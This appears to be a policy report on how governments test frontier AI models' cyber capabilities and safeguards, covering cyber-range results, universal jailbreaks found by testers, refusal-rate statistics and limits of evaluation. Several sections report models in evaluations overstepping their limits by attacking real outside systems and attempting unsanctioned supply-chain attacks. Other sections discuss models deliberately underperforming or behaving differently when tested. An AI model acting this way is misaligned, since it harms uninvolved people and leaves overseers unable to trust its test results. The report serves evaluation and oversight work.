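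UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

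| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| True rates that fit (95% interval) | 74–100% | 76–100% |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The models had to do more than apply known tools. UK AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

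A setup error gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended, so they could skip part of the work of reaching the protected systems. GPT-5.6 Sol still never succeeded, so if it had the same advantage, the error was not enough to make the range easy. But it is unclear how often the two Astra models would have succeeded from the intended starting point, or how much longer they would have taken.

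Several other features of Zero Energy also made it easier than a well-run company network. Zorz lists the ones that UK AISI reported:

- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack, although the automated protection software was running.
- UK AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well on the simulated machines.
- The systems had security updates only from before September 2026.

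The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, without cloud services, real users or the old, neglected systems that most large organisations have. It is hard to say whether this made it easier or harder to attack than a real network. At most companies, a model would have to deal with cloud services used for identity and security, but old systems and careless users would give it more opportunities.

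UK AISI also says its results may understate the danger. The models could perform better with better tools, a larger budget or a person steering them, and UK AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. With these reservations, Zero Energy is strong evidence that the two models can break into a small, hardened network that nobody is monitoring. It does not show whether they could do so while a security team was trying to stop them, because UK AISI has not yet published results from a range with the real-time response it planned in April.

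UK AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days, from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and would not fit into four days one after another, so UK AISI must have run some of them at the same time. OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the end of testing and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability. UK AISI's results, which support that rating, became public about two weeks after the launch.

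UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, far longer than it spent using it. It had estimated that models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, slightly less time than the range took to prepare. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out. Zero Energy still separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but success rates on it no longer distinguish the two Astra models from each other. They differ only in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time.

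The supply of realistic networks that the best models have not already beaten is a bigger constraint than money. Cost is unlikely to limit the number of attempts. At $168 each, the 73 attempts in the earlier example would cost about $12,000, although a model that keeps failing might use more tokens per attempt than one that succeeds, which would raise the cost.

### When tests reached real systems

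During 2026, models undergoing cyber tests also acted against people and systems outside the tests. UK AISI identified such an incident in its own evaluations in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise software maintained by someone uninvolved in the evaluation. AISI found no real-world harm but treated the incident as serious. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models.

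*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that UK AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in their own hacking tests. Meta also had an incident. The circumstances differed, but in each case a model undergoing a cyber evaluation did something its operators had not intended.

UK AISI gave the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the models used that access against real systems. Cutting a model off from the internet protects outsiders, but it also removes tools that an attacker could use, so the test may understate what the model can do.

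The incident also delayed UK AISI's work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. On 1 October, about two months after disclosing the incident, the institute announced that it could resume most evaluations. A pause of that length is about twice the 30 days that the American executive order allows for early government access.

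OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in early September, during the pause, and UK AISI's Zero Energy results for that model did not appear until December. The pause may have contributed to the delay, but UK AISI also needed five months to build the range.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release using Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole scenario, including the responses to the model's actions, instead of connecting the model to real machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks beyond its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. UK AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. A simulation like this can safely show what a model tries to do, but it is poor evidence of whether an attack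 would have worked, because there is no real software to break into.

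## Government testing of a model's safeguards

Safeguard testers try to get past a model's refusals and filters, so a very capable model may pass a test that a much weaker one fails.

Anthropic's Fable 5 has much the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, which scores far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development. But Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they detect cyber work, Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Anthropic's automated attacks on the safeguards succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media, although the tasks were mostly simple. By contrast, Kimi K3 is a weaker model, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

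### What testers receive

A hosted model usually has several layers of safeguards. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second, slower model reads them and blocks responses that break OpenAI's rules. Accounts that set off too many warnings may face human review, restrictions or a ban.

Testers need a version of the product close to the one customers will get, with its safeguards in place, and a list of requests it should refuse. Developers often also share internal information. For the GPT-5.6 series, OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of its monitoring model and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government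 testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, along with records of known weaknesses.

Real attackers have none of this, so they would probably need longer than a government tester to find the same weakness. They also risk losing their accounts. But there are many potential attackers, and they can keep trying long after a government team has moved on to the next model.

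### What counts as a finding

Testers call a successful way around the safeguards a jailbreak. A single prohibited answer is of limited use to an attacker, because serious cyber work with a model takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

A jailbreak also has to leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI measured this in its own testing of GPT-5.6 Sol with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found barely reduced the model's skill. The model solved 83.6 per cent of the tasks normally and 83.0 per cent under the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 per cent at first and none after OpenAI made changes. The final figure applies only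 to that jailbreak.

Whether something is a weakness also depends on what the developer meant to block. Anthropic has published a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent, and an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity. The company doesn't expect the classifiers to stop all routine, low-risk defensive work. If a tester gets the model to do work that the developer allows, reporting it as a broken safeguard would be a false alarm. The developer may still have chosen the wrong things to block, but that is a policy dispute that more testing won't settle.

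### UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of considerable cyber skill, since GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on UK AISI's expert tasks.

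OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. UK AISI could not confirm that the final set-up worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Outside experts had also run separate campaigns against the cyber safeguards, and the final set-up blocked every serious jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. But no published result shows whether that set-up would have stopped UK AISI's jailbreak or a variation on it.

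The six hours cover only the development of the attack. OpenAI gives no dates for the test or the changes, so readers cannot tell how many days passed between the finding and the fix. The reviewers quickly found a weakness but had not confirmed the repair when OpenAI published the system card.

UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair before GPT-5.6 launched in July. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

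### Weaknesses that developers fixed

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their earlier work with CAISI and UK AISI. NIST (2025) confirmed CAISI's involvement two weeks later. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the purpose as helping governments understand the risks and developers strengthen their systems.

The quickest fix on record was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI reporting them. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out this testing on the released version,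 so customers were exposed until the fix. Unlike a jailbreak, which helps a user misuse a product, these flaws put the users themselves at risk.

CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the two flaws, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, it would have cleared a product with a serious weakness.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse in 2025 took much longer. It began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. A test of the model alone would have missed some of the weaknesses, because they were in the product's configuration.

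Both agencies tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers for models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

| Product and type of risk | Government testers | Finding | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, takeover by an attacker | CAISI, July 2025 | Two flaws | Within one business day |
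| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological misuse | UK AISI, from May 2025 | More than a dozen reports | Repeated rounds until August; no separate times published |
| Claude models, misuse | CAISI and UK AISI, in the year to September 2025 | Several weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks | Not published |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | UK AISI, by April 2026 | Universal jailbreak in six hours | Not published; final fix unconfirmed |
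| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber misuse | UK AISI, by July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Reported jailbreaks addressed by launch; no separate times published |

The developers chose what to publish about most of these cases, so the table probably leaves out others. Fixes that went badly are the most likely to be missing.

A fix can also block legitimate users. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 after the June 2026 government order, which followed reports that users could get around the original safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

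### What a refusal rate measures

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 88.4 to 94.4 per cent for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 per cent for Sol, are much too far apart for the difference to be due to chance.

OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers had written to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is therefore partly due to how OpenAI built the test, and it doesn't mean that 41 per cent of ordinary harmful requests succeed. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also tested each model without the surrounding filters, so the full product should do better than these figures.

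A refusal rate is an average over prewritten attacks. It is useful for comparing two models or checking that an update has not made a model worse. An expert tester looks for one attack that works and changes the approach after each failure. GPT-5.5 refused 57 per cent of the same fixed set, but UK AISI's jailbreak had worked, with the filters in place, on every request that OpenAI supplied.

An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a high refusal rate. If 25 different attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one would succeed about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915²⁵ ≈ 0.89). The filters and account bans should lower those odds. But the layers' failures are not independent, because an expert designs a jailbreak to get through all of them at once, so multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake.

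OpenAI also runs a test that is closer to an expert search. An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. But the attacker is OpenAI's own, and a government team may find attacks that it misses.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A jailbreak that other people can reproduce proves that the safeguards have a weakness. When testers find nothing, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have needed more time or a different idea.

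The value of an unsuccessful search depends on its length. Suppose that a team has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work, and would need T hours on average. The probability of finding nothing in h hours is then

P(nothing found) = e^(−h/T).

If the average time to a finding is 100 hours, the team would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding nothing in a six-hour test and a 67 per cent chance in a 40-hour test. It would have to search for 300 hours to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. In general, h hours without a finding rule out only an average shorter than about h/3, at 95 per cent confidence.

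Before Fable 5's release, members of the public spent an estimated 1,000 hours making about 100,000 attempts to break its safeguards for rewards. They found two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. By the formula, people like them would need more than about 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. A government team with inside information might need far less time. Anthropic reports that CAISI has tested both the original and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". The reports of bypasses don't contradict that judgement, since strong safeguards can still have a weak point.

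Different teams find different jailbreaks. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and reported no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own searches found some that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. Its searchers could read the model's reasoning, which may explain why they succeeded. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches, and four private organisations tested the model for more than a month. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

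### Effort as a measure

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. On this view, testers should report how much work a jailbreak took as well as whether they found one. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have failed both models and hidden a large improvement.

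Time is only one measure of how hard safeguards are to bypass. Towards the end of the 2025 work on biological misuse, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all of OpenAI's safeguards, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user making the same attempts would probably have been banned before finding anything that worked.

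The hours a team needs to find a jailbreak are hard to compare between tests. A team gets faster as it learns a developer's system, so a shorter time on the next model may reflect practice rather than weaker safeguards. Automation can also reduce the time suddenly. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Only the first attacker has to do this work, because once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

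### Changes to the product

A developer can repair a safeguard in hours by changing a filter, policy or setting, without changing the underlying model. But a test result applies only to the set-up the testers used, and an update that fixes one weakness may introduce another. Developers can rerun old jailbreaks after every change, as OpenAI did for Astra, but this only checks for known attacks, and having experts search for new ones takes longer.

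Safeguards may also differ between customers. OpenAI gives approved defenders more permissive access, called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under the ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. A government test of the public product would therefore reveal very little about what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak Blue account.

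Testers who receive a model only after its release can still find weaknesses, but the first users will already have had access to the unrepaired version. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes this point about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to selected American organisations in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI.

Safeguard testing is least useful for open-weight models, because only the trained refusals come with the downloaded files, and users can remove those. The developer also gets no warning when someone spends weeks looking for a jailbreak. A good result on the hosted version is therefore not evidence that the weights are safe to publish. Reviewers have to assume that users can access all of the model's capabilities, so a capability test is more relevant.

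## Why tests understate or overstate what a model can do

A model's score in a capability test depends partly on how long testers let it work, which tools they give it, which version they test and what obstacles they put in its way. These choices can make the model look weaker than it would be in an attacker's hands, which can lead reviewers to clear a dangerous model, or stronger, which can lead to a false alarm.

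### Token budgets

A token limit ends an attempt even if the model is still making progress, so a limit that is too small lowers the score. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by UK AISI and Irregular in which models from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow. On about 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

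The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Each further gain therefore costs twice as much as the one before, and testers have to decide when to stop. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how steeply scores were still rising at the limit. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, then

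slope = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in the budget. A model that scored 60 per cent with 25 million tokens and 62 per cent with 50 million would have a slope of about 6.6. The researchers call growth weak when the slope is below 1. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they compared were above that level at the 50-million-token limit, so all ten scores are probably too low.

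The evidence from simulated networks on whether larger token budgets improve results has changed over time. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, reports no plateau. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at the test's limit of 100 million tokens, and expected further gains beyond it. But McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer checkpoint levelled off before 100 million tokens, with a high average that was still short of all 32 steps. A larger budget alone would probably have added little to that checkpoint's result.

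Extra tokens do not help with every kind of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising the token limit from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit.

A small token budget lowers results most on the longest tasks, because models need more tokens for work that takes people longer. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased UK AISI's estimate of the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, horizons also grew about 60 per cent faster with the larger budget, so they doubled in about five-eighths of the time. An official relying on the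 low-budget trend would overestimate the time until the next big improvement.

UK AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for this measure to compare new models with old ones. Without a limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A low limit may still rank models correctly. When UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, each open model matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million.

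### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. It includes the token budget, prompts, tools and scaffold. Poor elicitation lowers the score.

UK AISI used a simple scaffold and did not look for the best set-up for each open-weight model, so it says its results "likely slightly" underestimate those models. "Slightly" is a judgement, since nobody measured the shortfall. McFadyen and colleagues also chose simple methods, so that their results would show a minimum level of capability that other researchers could reproduce.

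Attackers have no reason to keep the set-up simple or comparable. Zhang points out that if they have a model's weights, they can also train it further for their task. With more time, reviewers can try more set-ups, but they cannot know that they have found the best one.

### Changes after the test

A review may test one checkpoint while the developer later releases a stronger one, like the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. UK AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite. But developers usually improve a model as they keep working on it, so testing an earlier checkpoint is more likely to cause a false clearance than a false alarm.

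Even a longer review can understate or overstate what a model can do if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime. Reviewers need to test the final version, or at least repeat the most important tests on it.

New tools can also make an unchanged model more capable. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites research on AgentFlow, which searches automatically for better scaffolds. The same model's success rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across publicly ranked scaffolds. AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, although this took seven days on a cluster of 192 processors.

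Tests may understate what a model can do because reviewers cannot use a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Falling prices can have the same effect, since an attacker may later be able to afford a token budget that seemed unrealistic during the review. Reviewers can retest a hosted model after its release, and the developer can then tighten access if necessary. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot restrict access after release, so reviewers can only use a new result to warn defenders.

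### Models that hold back

Testers usually assume that a model is doing its best. In 2025, van der Weij and colleagues found that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. In 2026, Riegler and colleagues cited this finding as one reason a model may be able to do more than its developer's tests show. The finding is not evidence that any model has deliberately underperformed in a government cyber test.

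A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. The test then understates the risk if the model avoids actions that would worry the testers, and overstates it if the model attacks more freely because it takes the target for a simulation. This matters most for tests of what a model tends to do.

If a model may be holding back on a test, only low scores are in doubt, because a model cannot write a working exploit without the skill to do so. Repeating the test does not resolve the doubt, since a model that holds back every time will score consistently low. Reviewers would need other evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning, and may depend on the developer for it.

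### Missing defenders, planted routes and a head start

On a range with no defenders, a model can work for hours without interruption, whereas a real company's security team might use that time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

How much a range without defenders inflates a score depends on how well the model can avoid detection, a skill that may be improving more slowly than others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, against 94 and 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Without defenders, a range measures the skills that improved but not evasion, which barely changed.

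A model that scores 52 per cent on evasion is still useful to an attacker who can choose among many targets. The earlier ranges also gave models no reason to avoid detection, so a model that attacked noisily there may be capable of a quieter attack.

Planted attack paths also raise scores, but UK AISI put none in Zero Energy, and the two Astra models still broke in. Scores may still overstate what a model can do if it has completed only a range with a planted path.

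A test that starts the model inside the network does not measure whether it could get in. If a model could enter one company in ten and complete the attack in 60 per cent of the networks it entered, it would succeed against 6 per cent of companies. For an attacker who already has a stolen password, the success rate would be closer to 60 per cent. Extra attempts on the same range would not measure how often a model could get in, but a few more days may be enough time to fix a set-up error like the one on Zero Energy and repeat the test.

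Models in UK AISI's tests are also told whether they have completed a task, although they get no hints about partial progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with such feedback and 9.3 without it. On command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on whether models eventually succeeded. Feedback probably gives models only a small advantage in cyber tests, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked.

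### Crediting the model with the system's work

Riegler and colleagues argue that testers overstate harm and credit models with abilities that partly belong to the software around them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Jailbreak tests overstate harm because they count apparent compliance, whether or not the answer would help anyone do damage.
2. Tests that give a model a scaffold overstate the model's own skill because they report the combined result as the model's.
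3. Changing the scaffold or the scoring can change the result greatly while the model stays the same.
4. Offensive capability therefore belongs to the model, the surrounding software and the test protocol together, and restricting access to the model acts on only one of them.

Researchers ran 225 automated attacks against each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and had other AI models judge the answers. The AI judges counted 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a researcher who read all of those answers found none that would help someone cause harm. For GPT-4o, the AI judges counted 60.9 per cent as successes, and the manual check confirmed 45.8 per cent. A buyer who rejected every model with an AI-judged jailbreak rate above 30 per cent would have rejected both, despite the large difference between them.

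Claude Sonnet 4's zero rate of harmful answers depends on one person's standard, applied once to each answer. Three automated graders using a published rubric put the rate between 1.9 and 11.6 per cent. They also rated GPT-4o much worse, so the main finding still holds. But that finding concerns tests in which an AI model judges written answers, and it has little bearing on capture-the-flag tests, where appearing to comply does not raise a model's score.

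For the second premise, the researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and combined it with conventional tools that search for suspicious patterns and feed the program hand-made inputs. The whole system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model triggered none, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

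The researchers had refined their tools against the same nine flaws over five versions, and they accept that the perfect score is little guide to results on other software. The difference between finding nine flaws and finding none is better evidence, because the model and the target stayed the same. One early version of the tools scored 100 per cent by reading the answers in the program's comments, which the researchers noticed and corrected.

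Riegler and colleagues did not vary the size of the model, so their experiment cannot show how much help a stronger model would need, and they do not claim that systems matter more than models. UK AISI and Irregular compared older and newer models with the same type of scaffold and concluded that the ability to use a large token budget depends on the model. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy also suggests that the model matters a great deal.

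The AgentFlow results support the third premise for stronger models, and a limited form of the conclusion follows. A score describes a model and its scaffold together, so reviewers should specify both. The researchers consider restricting access to models necessary but insufficient. They want whoever builds the scaffold to share the duty of assessing the resulting system. EU law gives that person no clear role. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses no training compute.

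### What an attacker could build

A reviewer can reply that the combined score of model and scaffold is the one that matters for a release, because attackers build scaffolds too. If a model breaks into a network with the testers' scaffold, a skilled attacker could probably write a similar one, so subtracting the scaffold's contribution would make the model look safer than it is. On this view, reviewers need an upper bound on what anyone could achieve with the model.

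Riegler and colleagues concede that a developer's own test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may have better scaffolds, more computing power or different ideas. They call restricting access "a rational hedge" against that uncertainty. They add that once the model is released, the developer also can't control any capabilities it failed to measure, especially if it has published the weights.

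Another argument for restrictions is that building a good scaffold takes expertise. The system that found all nine flaws took months to design, and an ordinary attacker with only the small model would have failed. Riegler and colleagues reply that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that published scaffolds save everyone else the work.

Reviewers need the combined score to judge what a capable attacker could do with the new model. They also need to know what the same attacker could do with a model that is already available, so they can judge whether withholding the new one would help. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity uses this kind of baseline. It scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can get an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help.

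A high score proves only the minimum a model can do. The maximum depends on assumptions about the attacker, so no test provides a true upper bound. Zhang proposes that testers state those assumptions in advance, as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial. Testers would describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

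### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a government restricts any model that succeeds in at least 20 per cent of attempts at a set of hard tasks. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by the same amount, that amount is 25 / log₂ 25 ≈ 5.4 percentage points.

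The model would then score about 17.5 per cent with a limit of 10 million tokens and 23 per cent with 20 million. The government would clear the same model under the lower limit and restrict it under the higher one. At the prices UK AISI paid, the higher limit would cost only a few dollars more per attempt.

An attacker could also divide 50 million tokens among 25 short attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, instead of using them all on one long attempt with a 30 per cent chance. If the short attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72). On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders. Repetition would also not help if the 5 per cent were an average across tasks, with the model always solving one task in 20 and never solving the others.

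Writing a token limit into the rule would make verdicts consistent, but the same number of tokens can cost far more with one model than with another. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The rule would treat these runs alike, although an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run.

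Some developers' thresholds specify an attacker's resources. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists one from the developer Magic, in which the attacker is a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. A model reaches the threshold if it gives this attacker a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure, but testers still have to decide what chance is "substantial".

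OpenAI's "Critical" threshold refers to attacks on "hardened" targets. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, depending on how much protection each company expects a hardened target to have, and a more precise score would not settle that question.

Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence of real risk. They propose Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities from several kinds of evidence and show how uncertain the resulting estimate is. Officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

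For a model near a capability threshold, "cannot rule out" may be the most accurate conclusion. OpenAI used those words in August 2026 about whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a month before it rated the model Critical. In February, Anthropic had warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon become "difficult or impossible". The warning, which Zhang quotes, concerned weapons of mass destruction, but the same difficulty applies to cyber tests whose scores are still rising when the test reaches its limit. In the United States, the threshold for government access is classified, so outsiders cannot tell what budget or attacker it is based on.

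### Which errors more time reduces

More attempts reduce the effect of chance, and testers can run them in parallel without making the review much longer. But they cannot run the steps of a single long attempt in parallel, because each step depends on the ones before it. An attempt ten times as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take about 18 days, more than half of the 30 days the American executive order allows.

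UK AISI is working on two ways to save time. It is trying to identify the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks, and to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. Reliable predictions would shorten a review, but only for errors in the first part of this table:

| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| **More time helps** | | |
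| Too few attempts | Either direction | More attempts, run side by side |
| Small token budget | Too low | Longer attempts |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | More work on tools and prompts, with no guarantee of finding the best |
| Accidental head start | Too high | Correcting the set-up and repeating the test |
| **Different evidence needed** | | |
| Earlier checkpoint | Usually too low | Tests of the version that the developer will release |
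| Tools that appear later | Too low | New tests after release |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Evidence about the model's reasoning |
| Saturated tasks | Hides differences between models | Harder, unfamiliar tasks |
| No active defenders | Too high | Tests against people or software that respond |
| Planted route | Too high | Networks without one |
| Start inside the network | Too high for an attack from outside | Tests of how models get in |

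Even when reviewers know what evidence is missing, they may not be able to produce it during a review. A new cyber range, for example, takes so long to build that it has to be ready before the model arrives.

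## Reviews that rely on the developer's evidence and outside assessors

A developer has usually tested its model before any government sees it, so officials can save time by reading the developer's results instead of running their own tests. The developer measures the model against the thresholds in its safety framework and writes a report. A regulator or outside assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

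An assessor needs more than the published report. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave the non-profit METR five passages it had cut from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a review in 2025, METR also interviewed key employees. Neither review concerned cyber capability, but a cyber review would need the same kinds of material.

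A first opinion could take only days, since the tests are already done, but thorough reviews have taken months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week assessment of AI agents inside four developers and came out nine weeks after the assessment ended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and concerned models from mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, in which case the public found out almost four months late.

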